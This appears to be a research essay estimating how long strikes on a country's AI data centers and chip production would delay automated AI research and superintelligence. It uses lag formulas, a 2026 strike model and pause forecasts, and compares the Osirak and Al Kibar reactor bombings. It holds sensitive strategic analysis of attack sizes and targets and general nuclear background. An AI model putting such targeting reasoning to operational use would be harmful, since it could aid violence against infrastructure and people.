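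| Share of chips destroyed | Stock doubles every | Lag on the day of the strike | Lag after one year | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 months | 9 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 90% | 9 months | 30 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 99% | 9 months | 60 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 90% | 7 months | 23 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 90% | 18 months | 60 months | 22 months | 11 months |

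Destroying 99% of the chips instead of 90% doubles the lag on the first day but adds less than a month to it a year later. By then the country has received so many new chips that the few that survived the attack hardly matter. These new chips also keep the rebuild time short. A country that loses 90% of its chips is back to its original stock in just over eight months, and one that lost every chip would need nine months, the time its stock would normally take to double.

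The last row could describe a supply-limited project under tighter export controls than today's. Its stock takes twice as long to double, and after two years the project is still almost a year behind.

### When new supply falls too

Suppose the attack also reduces deliveries to a share s of what they would have been. The stock after t years is then 100 × (1 − f + s × (e^(gt) − 1)). If the strike destroys 90% of the chips and deliveries fall to a tenth, this simplifies to 10 × e^(gt). At every later date during the shortage, the country has a tenth of the chips it would have had, so the lag stays at 30 months. With a seven-month doubling time, it would stay at 23 months.

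If the shortage lasts for years, the lag approaches −ln(s)/g regardless of the size of the first strike. That is nine months if half the usual chips arrive, 21 months if a fifth arrive and 30 months if a tenth arrive. Permanently halving a country's chip supply without hitting any data centers would eventually cause a longer lag than destroying 99% of its installed chips once.

### From chips to milestones

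The formula gives only the lag in chips and leaves out the work the project couldn't do while it was short of them. Suppose the project needs as much calculation as its chips would have done over the next 12 months without the bombing. If it loses 90% of its chips but its supply of new ones is intact, the work takes 17 months. By then the project is less than four months behind in chips, but it finishes five months late because it did so little work in the first half year. The delay is similar for other amounts of work. It is 4.5 months for work that would have taken three months, and 3.4 months for work that would have taken two years. If the supply of new chips also falls by 90%, the 12 months of work takes 36 months.

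The formula also assumes that a powered hall is ready for every new chip, treats a whole country as one project, and leaves out the effect of better methods.

### A fuller model of strikes

In 2026 a researcher published a more detailed model of attacks on American and Chinese compute, along with its code. The model estimates how long an attack would delay two milestones: an AI that could fully automate AI research, and a superintelligence. The author sets each milestone at a level of effective compute, which counts better methods as well as chips. The defender reaches the milestone when it can train an AI with that much effective compute.

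The estimate of how fast the world's compute will grow comes from a forecast by Romeo Dean, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Most of the other inputs come from Epoch AI's data, including how each country divides its chips among sites. The author starts from an outside estimate that China has about 14% of the world's compute, and lowers it to 9% by the date of the strike, expecting the United States to have partly closed off imports, smuggling and remote access by then.

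The author uses the AI Futures Project's own model of software progress to predict how quickly methods improve. In that model, researchers find improvements by running experiments, and AI systems gradually take over the research. A strike therefore leaves the project with fewer chips and also slows its search for better methods, because it can run fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers. But the more capable the AI systems already are, the more the project can still achieve with its remaining chips.

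The author runs the model with and without an attack, and the delay is the difference between the two dates. The runs differ in the share of a country's compute that the attack destroys, whether it also hits chip production, whether the attacker strikes once or keeps striking, and whether the government then gives the surviving chips to one laboratory.

### Small, medium and large attacks

The author calls an attack minimal if it hits only data centers or only chip production. A single attack that destroys 50% to 90% of a country's current compute has little effect on either milestone, because under the formula new chips soon outnumber the lost ones.

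An attack on chip production alone has a peak effect nearly ten times as large. The author estimates that losing the most advanced chip factories and packaging plants would remove more than 90% of new compute for years, even if the makers of memory and lithography machines survived. But this attack has the most effect early and much less as the milestone approaches, and early on, few people would have evidence that the project was dangerous.

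Suppose a country will reach superintelligence when its stock of chips reaches a certain size, and the stock doubles every nine months. Three years before that date, the country has only 6% of the chips it needs, so factories still have to produce the other 94%. A year before, it has 40%. Three months before, it has 79%, so an attack on the factories could block only the last 21%.

A medium attack hits both data centers and chip production. Its maximum delay isn't much longer than that of attacking production alone, but it remains effective when the project is closer to the milestone. This is because a country that has lost most of its installed chips needs new ones, even if it had nearly enough before the strike.

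In the maximal attack, the attacker destroys 90% of the installed chips and then 90% of the new ones each month, indefinitely. The attacker also damages the factories. If they make a tenth of their usual output and the attacker destroys 90% of that, only 1% of the expected chips survive, which means a lasting lag of five years under the formula. This attack causes by far the longest delays in the strike model. Each further cut in chips also does more harm than the last, because a project gives up its least useful work first.

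Even so, the model never gives a delay of more than three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence. Late in development, AI systems do much of the research and methods improve very quickly, so the project needs fewer and fewer chips to finish.

The author also gives an overall range of roughly one to five years. This is compatible with the three-year limit because that limit applies only to late attacks, and earlier ones can cause longer delays. Some results fall outside the range. In a separate run with the same model of software progress, the author simulated a 90% cut to the leading laboratory's present and future compute, along with an attack on chip production. An early attack delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years, and one just before training would have finished delayed it by six months. The one-to-five-year range is best read as a summary of the larger attacks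 at various dates, while a one-time attack on data centers causes a delay of less than a year.

The author expects even a multi-year delay to require strikes on several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country and on its suppliers. Destroying a single data center would probably cause far less delay than the range suggests.

### Centralization of compute

A government could respond to an attack by reassigning the country's surviving chips to one leading project. In the strike model, the leading laboratory gets 90% of both the surviving chips and all new ones, stops serving customers, and uses all its chips for research. If the government does this in the same month as a medium attack, the delay nearly disappears.

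Suppose the leading laboratory uses 12 of the country's 100 units of compute, roughly OpenAI's share of the compute in the United States at the end of 2025. The strike model starts with 37% of the laboratory's compute going to customers, which leaves 7.6 units for research. A strike then destroys 90 of the 100 units, spread evenly across users. If the government gives the laboratory nine of the remaining ten, the laboratory has nine units for research, more than before the attack.

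The laboratory could also end up slightly worse off. The author expects the share that serves customers to fall to about 9% over time. The laboratory would then have had about 11 research units before the strike, so falling to nine would be a small loss.

An attack on chip production alone leaves all 100 units running. If the attack frightened the government into centralizing them, the laboratory would go from 7.6 research units to 90, almost twelve times as many. Only a long shortage of new chips would outweigh that increase, so the attacker could easily bring superintelligence closer by mistake.

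But a country can gain from centralizing its compute only once. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic increased their compute faster than the rest of the industry in 2025, when the world's stock of compute tripled, and that they might absorb much of the remainder within a few years. If the leading laboratory already used half of the country's compute, mostly for research, a 90% strike followed by centralization would leave it with about a fifth of what it had. CSIS expects China to centralize its compute anyway, building clusters of more than 100,000 chips so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the American ones. If China had already given that laboratory 90 of its 100 units of compute, a 90% strike would leave the laboratory with nine units, and China would have only one more to reassign to it.

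The strike model probably also overstates how useful the reassigned chips would be. A government can transfer control of them in a day, but if the strike hit the largest sites, most of the surviving chips would be scattered across small ones, and training across sites is difficult. Every company that gave up its chips would also have to stop serving its own customers.

### If the chips never came back

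Another calculation from 2026 gives a median estimate that AI development would take about six times as long if a company's compute for research and training fell to a tenth and stayed there. It puts an 80% chance on the true figure being between 3.5 and eight times. For a cut made two years before AI can automate coding, the median is about five times.

The usual models of AI progress, including the AI Futures Project's, handle sudden losses of computing power poorly. They add up all the computation a company has ever used for training and multiply the total by the efficiency of its current methods. If a modeler cuts that total to a tenth after a strike, the company's best AI immediately becomes much less capable in the model, even though the company still has the weights. If the modeler leaves the total unchanged, the model applies every new method to training runs that finished years ago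 and understates the strike's effect. The delay calculation avoids both errors by counting each month's training at the efficiency of that month's methods.

Progress first slows tenfold after the cut, because the company does a tenth as much training. It then recovers somewhat as methods improve. Two things decide how far. The first is how much research slows. Call that factor c; it is less than ten, because a company with fewer chips keeps its best experiments. The second is how much harder new improvements become as methods get better, which a number β measures. To reach the same level of capability with a tenth of the chips, the company needs better methods than it would otherwise have needed, and these are harder to find. In the long run, development is slower by a factor of:

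N = (c × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

If improvements never get harder to find, β is zero and N is just c. If they get harder very quickly, N approaches ten, because better methods can no longer make up for missing chips. With a c of four and a β of one, N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. (These two values are only for illustration.)

Turning the sixfold figure into a delay requires an estimate of how long development would have taken without the bombing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate of 18 months from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At six times that length, development would take nine years, a delay of 7.5 years. The strike model gave the same delay for an early, lasting cut of 90%. The match is partly luck, because the sixfold figure compares two companies whose compute never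 grows, while the 18-month estimate allows for growth. Both calculations also use the AI Futures Project's assumptions, so neither confirms the other.

Nobody has proposed a realistic way to limit a large country to a tenth of its compute for nine years. The figure is more relevant to an isolated project.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest a milder lasting cut, in which AI companies could use only 15% of their compute to develop more capable models. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period when AI rapidly improves itself) by about a year. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this research before the cap. Falling to 15% is like losing about three-quarters of all present and future research chips, for which the formula gives a lag of about 19 months. Their estimate may be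 shorter because better methods partly make up for missing chips.

### How much depends on AI doing the research?

The AI Futures Project expects AI systems to speed up research so much that the last stages of development take months. If that is wrong, a bombed project will need more chips to finish, and the strike model's delays are too short.

These forecasts are sensitive to uncertain assumptions about research. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a variant of the AI Futures Project's model, separates two kinds of judgment that research requires. One is choosing small experiments whose results will hold up in large runs. The other is knowing whether a good test result reflects something of real value, which is harder to check and so harder to train an AI to do. If AI improves at both equally fast, the model predicts that an AI will outperform top experts in June 2027. If it improves at the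 second kind only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. Changing this one assumption delays the date by 20 months, about as much as many of the attacks do in the strike model.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) rules out a runaway improvement in software. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI can complete, and assumes that how fast people find better methods depends on the compute available for experiments. Time horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates, and under these assumptions their growth rates are proportional. If compute grows half as fast, so does time horizon, and an advance that would have taken three years takes six.

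How long a strike delays the project depends on how compute grows afterward. A single attack on data centers leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged, so the project still catches up. If chip deliveries fall to a tenth but keep growing at the old rate, the project stays behind by a fixed amount. If chip production stopped completely, compute would stop growing, and progress would eventually slow to almost nothing. In the strike model, by contrast, AI researchers running on the surviving chips would still reach the project's goal. For a long blockade or the loss of the main chip factories, the estimated delay therefore depends more on which of these two models is used than on how many data centers the attacker destroyed.

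The strike model also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, although some help much more in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this difference would do little to prevent rapid progress on a fixed number of chips, because companies probably test their methods every few months at close to their current scale. But a laboratory that suddenly lost nine-tenths of its chips would have tuned its methods for runs it no longer had the chips for, and would lose some of their benefit. The delay would therefore be longer than the strike model gives, though nobody has calculated by how much.

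### Money, power and people

The strike model assumes that the defender pays whatever it takes to keep building on the original schedule, although the author expects private investors to pull back after an attack. If only half the planned construction went ahead, the formula gives a lasting lag of nine months, even after the project has made up for the original strike. The assumption is therefore more likely to hold for a government willing to pay than for a private company.

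The author also counts only the loss of compute, but a large attack would probably damage power and cooling too. Suppose a country loses 90% of its chips and can't install any new ones for six months. After those six months it is 36 months behind in chips, compared with 11 if it had kept installing them. If it then installs all the waiting chips at once, the lag falls to 11 months, but the country doesn't recover the work it missed. If damage to the grid slows construction for years, the lag lasts longer.

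Losing staff would also lengthen the delay, especially if the attack came early. In the AI Futures Project's model, research depends more on experiments and less on human labor as AI systems take over the work. A laboratory that had automated most of its research could lose many engineers without slowing down much, as long as someone could keep the chips running.

The calculation for the maximal attack probably overstates its effect, because it assumes that the attacker can find and destroy nine-tenths of all new chips every month for years, even as the defender spreads them out and protects them. If the factories were working normally, destroying nine-tenths of new chips would produce a long-run lag of 30 months, while destroying only half would produce a lag of nine months.

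If chip production continues, the formula's estimate of a few months is a reasonable starting point for an attack that an enemy could carry out against the United States. Damage to power and financing could easily double that delay. The estimates of several years depend on stopping the supply of chips, and their accuracy depends mainly on how well AI can replace human researchers and experiments.

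### A six-week pause at Anthropic

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI developers need to slow down enough to get through this period safely. Amodei puts the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January, in a passage of the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He considers that very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

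The effect on AI development may be much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is probably this short because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can still run experiments and improve their methods, and pretraining will benefit from whatever they have found when it starts in January.

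Anthropic also keeps its chips and continues to receive new ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* makes the general point that a laboratory that slows down reaches each later level of capability with more compute than it would otherwise have had. If Anthropic's compute doubles every nine months, it will have about 11% more after six weeks. A bombed project would resume with less compute than before, so the two-to-three-day estimate doesn't apply to a strike that puts a data center out of action for six weeks.

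Lifland's estimates for another kind of delay are more useful for thinking about strikes. Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland expects that doing so throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These waits affect research directly and recur with every new model, so their effects add up.

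A strike could resemble either kind of delay. If it destroyed chips that a project was using only for pretraining, the researchers could keep working elsewhere and might lose little time, as long as the project soon found other chips for the run. If it destroyed the chips used for experiments and for running AI researchers, it would slow that work until the project replaced them. The AI Futures Project expects that work to drive most future progress.

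## Did Iraq and Syria rebuild after their reactors were bombed?

Nobody can yet check the calculated delays against a real attack on a leading AI project. The closest record comes from nuclear programs. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, both before they had started up. Neither country ever replaced its reactor, and as far as anyone knows, Syria stopped its program. But Iraq turned to another way of making bomb material, and by early 1991 it may have been less than a year from a crude weapon.

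### Two routes to bomb material

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium-238, which makes up more than 99% of natural uranium, absorbs neutrons. Workers then dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. Enriching uranium doesn't require a reactor. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosion, and an enrichment plant raises that share to around 90% by exploiting the slight difference in weight between the two kinds. A large reactor is hard to hide, and most countries can't build one without a foreign supplier. Enrichment machines can fit into ordinary factory buildings, but a country may need many years to make them work.

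### What Osirak could have done

Iraq had run a small Soviet research reactor since the late 1960s, and around the end of 1974 it began asking France for a larger reactor of the gas-graphite type, which makes plutonium efficiently. The political scientist Dan Reiter wrote in a 2005 article, *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, that such a reactor could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused and instead sold Iraq a 40-megawatt research reactor designed for testing how materials stand up to radiation. The French called it Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, said publicly in September 1975 that the purchase was the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon.

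Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made differ about tenfold. The table combines figures from Reiter, the CIA assessment *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), and *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997), by the former weapons inspector David Albright. The last column shows how long it would take at each rate to produce 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate.

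| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, using only spare positions in the core | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| French | About 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israeli | About 8 kg | 1 year |
| CIA, with a blanket of uranium around the core | Up to 10 kg | 10 months |

All of these rates assume that Iraq could cheat without anyone stopping it. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear sites. IAEA inspectors would have visited Osirak every two to four weeks and probably installed cameras. French technicians worked there daily, and Iraq had agreed to let them inspect the site until 1989. Reiter reports that diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the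 reactor pool. The CIA strongly doubted that Iraq could build a blanket around the core without the French or the IAEA noticing. The reactor would also have needed about six loads of fuel instead of the usual three or four, and France supplied the fuel.

Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, and other critics had less faith in the inspections. They argued that Iraq could move material between visits, black out the cameras on the pretext of wartime precautions, or keep inspectors away. Iraq did keep them out for a few months after Iranian jets bombed the site in September 1980, but some French technicians stayed during that time, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

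The fuel itself was dangerous because France had agreed to supply uranium enriched to 93%, which is pure enough for a bomb. It sent about 12 kilograms in 1980, roughly half of what the IAEA counts as enough for one weapon. French engineers had meanwhile developed Caramel, a fuel enriched to only 7% and useless for bombs. Before the raid, Iraq refused to accept Caramel, and France held to the original contract, partly because the new fuel wasn't yet on sale.

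### The raid and the rebuilding that never happened

Israel first tried sabotage. Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* reports that Israeli agents bombed the reactor core in 1979 while it was waiting for shipment in a French port, but only damaged it. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed the unfinished reactor near Baghdad in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

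The CIA found that the bombs had destroyed the reactor's containment vessel and the control room beside it but had done little or no damage to many underground parts. It estimated that the French would need one to three years to rebuild the reactor, or longer if Israel interfered again. Iraq could therefore have had it back by about 1984. Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay for the rebuilding.

France never rebuilt the reactor. Its new president, François Mitterrand, wanted tighter controls on nuclear exports. By early 1982 his government was insisting that any rebuilt reactor run on Caramel fuel, and by 1984 it had shelved the project. The damage was repairable, but Iraq's loss was permanent because France wouldn't replace the reactor.

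Iraq then tried and failed to buy a reactor elsewhere. In 1985 it began Project 182, a secret plan to build one itself, using pumps, heat exchangers and generators from the wreck of Osirak. The design needed heavy water, a rare form of water that Iraq didn't know how to produce. The IAEA later concluded that Project 182 had never got beyond theoretical studies, and Iraq had mostly abandoned it by 1988. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but by then it no longer needed the reactor to get a bomb.

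### Iraq changes its route

Within months of the raid, Saddam Hussein released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading Iraqi nuclear physicist he had jailed in 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. Saddam asked him to build a nuclear weapon in secret. Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors would keep visiting the ruined reactor and report that nothing was happening there. In late 1981, Iraq set up a new office under Jafar to enrich uranium and hid it from the IAEA.

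Reiter reports that the nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterward. The staff figure fits a 1993 CIA estimate that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. The budget is harder to confirm, because Albright puts the cost of the enrichment work, the largest part of the program, at more than $1 billion. That leaves a wide gap even if the rest of the program was expensive. Either figure is well above what Iraq had spent before the raid.

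Iraq tried five methods of enriching uranium. It relied at first on electromagnetic separation, in which a machine fires electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter atoms curve more sharply than the heavier ones, so the machine can collect them separately. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and later published much of the technology. Jafar's engineers also liked that the main equipment wasn't on export control lists and had no fast-spinning parts, which they didn't yet know how to make.

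Iraq was slow to develop the magnetic machines. In 1987 it hired a Yugoslav company to help build a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and began a copy of the plant farther north. Each was supposed to make 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. By August 1990 Tarmiya was at least a year behind schedule. Albright estimates that it couldn't have produced its first 15 kilograms before 1992, or before 1993 if Iraq failed to find partly enriched uranium to start from.

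A rival group under the engineer Mahdi Obeidi worked first on gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through very fine barriers, and got poor results. In 1987 it moved to a new site and began to focus on centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that push the heavier atoms outward. German experts helped it extensively from 1988 to 1990. By August 1990 the group had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000, which together would have made 10 kilograms a year. Jafar expected them to be ready by 1993 or 1994. Iraq was also preparing to test a chemical method on a larger scale, but its program to separate uranium with lasers had made little progress.

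After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam's government ordered a crash program to build one bomb within six months. It planned to use the highly enriched fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for research reactors, which the IAEA was still checking. This included French fuel for Osirak that the raid had left behind. The work was several months late when American and allied bombing began in January 1991. UN and IAEA inspectors later judged that Iraq could have finished a nuclear explosive by the middle or end of that year if it had solved the remaining technical problems. The device would have been about 120 centimeters across, too wide for Iraq's existing missiles, which could carry a warhead 70 to 80 centimeters across.

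It can therefore be right to say either that Iraq was very close to a bomb in 1991 or that it was years away, depending on the source of the uranium. Iraq was perhaps months from one crude device made from other countries' fuel. It was at least a year or two from producing enough uranium of its own for a first bomb, and longer from a regular supply. Albright estimated, according to Reiter, that Iraq would have had enough of its own uranium for two bombs by 1995 and for three more each year from 1997.

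### What outsiders saw

In August 1981, State Department analysts wrote that the raid had temporarily set back Iraq's nuclear research but might have increased its interest in nuclear weapons (The Independent, 2021). In June 1983, about a year and a half after Jafar's office opened, the CIA still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq". It thought Iraq couldn't produce bomb material before the 1990s without much more foreign help, and that even then Iraq would need someone to sell it a large reactor.

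The CIA got the date roughly right but watched for the wrong equipment. It expected Iraq to replace what it had lost, and saw other sources of bomb material only as distant possibilities. It paid close attention to Iraq's talks with Italy about a power reactor, which would have been much easier to spot than a workshop building magnets. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief by the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, warns that a strike can give other countries a false sense of security in this way.

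### Did the raid buy time?

Many politicians have credited the raid with keeping Iraq from having a bomb in the 1991 Gulf War. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during that war, thanked the Israeli pilots. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the pilots had delayed Iraq's program by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had worked on Iraq at the White House, accepted that the raid only delayed the program, but thought the delay was just long enough, because the war and the inspections that followed stopped Iraq for good.

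Jeremy Tamsett makes what Reiter considers the best defense of the raid. He argues that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which raised scientific and supply problems that Iraq still hadn't solved ten years later. He adds that Iraq could otherwise have spent the same money and talent on secret reactors.

Reiter replies that Osirak would never have given Iraq the plutonium, because the reactor was a poor producer, foreign technicians were always there, and France would have cut off the fuel if it saw signs of cheating. He notes that Tamsett assumes Osirak could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, far above even the Israeli estimate. As for the secret reactors, Iraq started Project 182 only because it had lost Osirak, and it planned to build the new reactor partly from the old one's parts.

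The size of the delay depends mostly on whether inspections would have worked. If Osirak had started at the beginning of 1982 and Iraq had secretly diverted all the plutonium it could, it would have had 8 kilograms by 1990 at the CIA's lower rate, by 1986 at the Iraqi scientists' rate, and by 1983 at the Israeli rate. Its actual program couldn't have made a comparable amount of enriched uranium before 1992. The raid therefore delayed Iraq's first homemade bomb material by two to nine years if inspections would have failed completely, and not at all if they would have succeeded. Even nine years is well short of Barak's 15.

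Reiter also argues that Iraq wouldn't have had a weapon by 1991 even with enough plutonium, because its scientists hadn't yet learned how to shape the explosives, start the chain reaction or make the device small enough to deliver. This argument is less convincing than his point about inspections. Iraq has said that it formally decided in 1988 to build a weapon because it expected to have its own enriched uranium within a few years. If it had expected plutonium in 1985, it might well have started designing one sooner.

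The raid may even have brought a bomb closer. Jafar told inspectors that the attack was a good catalyst for the enrichment program, and that Iraq couldn't have carried out the program without the attack. Reiter also bases his case partly on memoirs by other Iraqi scientists. In *Osirak Revisited*, the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis (2005) says the scientists agree that the secret enrichment effort began in the days just after the raid. He thinks the attack turned a "virtual" bomb program into a real one, and says he would rather face a plutonium reactor under inspection than a hidden enrichment program.

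These witnesses had some reason to describe their earlier work as innocent and to blame Israel for what came later. The Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility *Began* Weapons Program* quotes the physicist Richard Wilson, who visited the wreck in 1982 and also called the program before 1981 peaceful. But that is hard to reconcile with what Saddam said in 1975. Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi nuclear scientist, wrote that Saddam directly ordered a bomb in 1979, although former colleagues and inspectors have accused Hamza of exaggerating. Iraq was also at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 and might have expanded its program for that reason alone.

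*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the raid had mixed effects. On this account, Iraq had ambitions but no organized weapons program before the raid. It wanted Osirak mainly for practice, so that it could later run a better reactor free of inspection. The raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, as the raid's defenders say, but it also led Iraq to start a determined secret weapons program. That program was grossly inefficient, but after ten years it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that such an attack can raise the long-term risk of a country getting the bomb.

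The evidence best supports the view that the raid made Iraq's technical problem harder but also made Iraq much more willing to spend money to solve it. Nobody can say which effect would have been larger, because another war interrupted the program before it finished.

### Why Iraq did not recover after 1991

The bombing campaign of early 1991 halted most of Iraq's nuclear work but missed much of the infrastructure, because the attackers didn't know where it was. Richard Betts writes in *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006) that coalition aircraft destroyed the known nuclear sites, but UN inspectors then discovered a huge infrastructure that Western intelligence had known nothing about. One enrichment site, at Zaafaraniyah near Baghdad, survived largely intact. The United States hit it with cruise missiles in January 1993, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

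Bombing alone would probably have left Iraq able to start again. Iraq apparently tried to continue parts of the crash program after the ceasefire, until inspectors stopped it in May 1991. Security Council Resolution 687, passed on 3 April, had banned Iraq from having any material or equipment for nuclear weapons. The IAEA and a UN commission, which had unusual powers, searched the country, destroyed machines and buildings, and by 1994 had sent the last of the highly enriched fuel abroad. Trade sanctions made replacement equipment hard to buy.

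Even with this access, the inspectors needed years to understand what Iraq had built. In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents it had hidden, along with 17 tonnes of special steel and enough carbon fiber for more than 1,000 centrifuges. Iraq also said many of the weapons teams were still together and working on other things.

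Iraq kept its experts and, for several years, many of its documents and some of its materials. In 1993 the CIA estimated that Iraq could make enough material for a bomb in five to seven years if both sanctions and inspections ended. Iraq wasn't making steady progress toward a bomb after inspectors left in December 1998, though Albright wrote in 2002 that their absence raised deep concern that it was. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraq's weapons after the American invasion of 2003, found that Saddam had ended the nuclear program in 1991 and that Iraq hadn't made a concerted effort to restart it.

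Iraq had most of the same nuclear experts after 1991 as after 1981, but their knowledge was enough for a new program only when Iraq could also buy what it needed and build in secret. After 1981, Iraq had money and German suppliers, and no one inspected its new sites. After 1991, it faced inspections for more than seven years and sanctions for twelve.

### Al Kibar

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates in Syria's eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. In April 2008, American officials said it had been an almost complete reactor that North Korea had helped build, and released photographs they said were taken inside. Israel didn't acknowledge the raid until 2018.

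Syria denied that it had built a reactor, removed the wreckage and put up a new building over the foundations. It let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008, then refused to let them return or to answer most of their questions. IAEA head Rafael Grossi has since said that Syria very possibly set off explosions at the site to hinder any investigation (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*). In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the bombed building was "very likely" a reactor, and its board reported Syria to the Security Council for breaking its obligations. The IAEA (2025) still used the wording "very likely".

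The evidence has become much stronger since then. In 2024, Bashar al-Assad's government let IAEA inspectors take samples at three related locations. Arms Control Today (2025) reported that the inspectors found many particles of processed natural uranium at one of them, and that some of the particles could have come from an early step in making fuel. Rebels overthrew Assad that December. The new government let the IAEA go wherever it asked, and in July 2026 the government told the agency about a store of nuclear material that Assad's government had never declared.

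Inspectors visited the store in August. They had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Of this, 55 tonnes were in finished fuel rods made in Syria (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). The rest was scrap and waste. North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon holds about 50 tonnes of the same kind of fuel, so Syria seems to have had roughly one full load ready.

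Excavation at Al Kibar has uncovered a cooling system that fits a reactor. Zappei (2026) reports in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* that the IAEA has now confirmed the building was an unfinished gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor. France had refused to sell Iraq this efficient type. Grossi called the reactor almost complete and very efficient at making bomb material, but said nobody can judge what the government of the time intended. Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* that the IAEA's board declared on 9 September 2026 that Syria was no longer in breach of its obligations.

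North Korea's role is less certain than the reactor's existence. The design resembles Yongbyon, American intelligence agencies say that North Korea helped, and the IAEA said in 2011 that its information also suggested this. But the agency's latest investigation didn't settle whether North Korea was involved, and Grossi said in September that nobody had asked him to pursue the question further. Syria would have needed a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel, so even a finished reactor wouldn't have given it a bomb at once. One location related to the reactor was for "planned reprocessing activities", according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). But the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, says the new findings don't show how far Syria had got with reprocessing.

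### Why Syria did not rebuild

No replacement for Al Kibar has been found in the 19 years since the raid. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), several research and storage sites survived but were mostly inactive. Inspectors found no nuclear material or equipment at two other places they visited in August 2026, but were still waiting for laboratory results. In 2015 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that Western agencies suspected a new underground site near the Lebanese border, but nobody has confirmed it.

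The CIA missed an Iraqi program that came to employ thousands of people, so this kind of negative evidence should be treated with care. The evidence from Syria is better in one respect, because Assad's opponents now run the country and have good reason to reveal what he hid. They could still have missed a second reactor, as they missed the uranium for a year and a half, but a reactor building would be harder to overlook than the walled-up storeroom that held the uranium.

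Nobody has found any sign that Syria began another reactor in the three and a half years between the raid and the start of its civil war. American officials said that construction of the first reactor had started in 2001, so it took about six years to reach near-completion. If Syria had begun another immediately after the raid and worked at the same pace, it would have been more than half built when the war broke out. The war would be enough to explain why Syria built nothing after 2011, because the government was fighting to survive and the Islamic State held the area around Al Kibar for several years.

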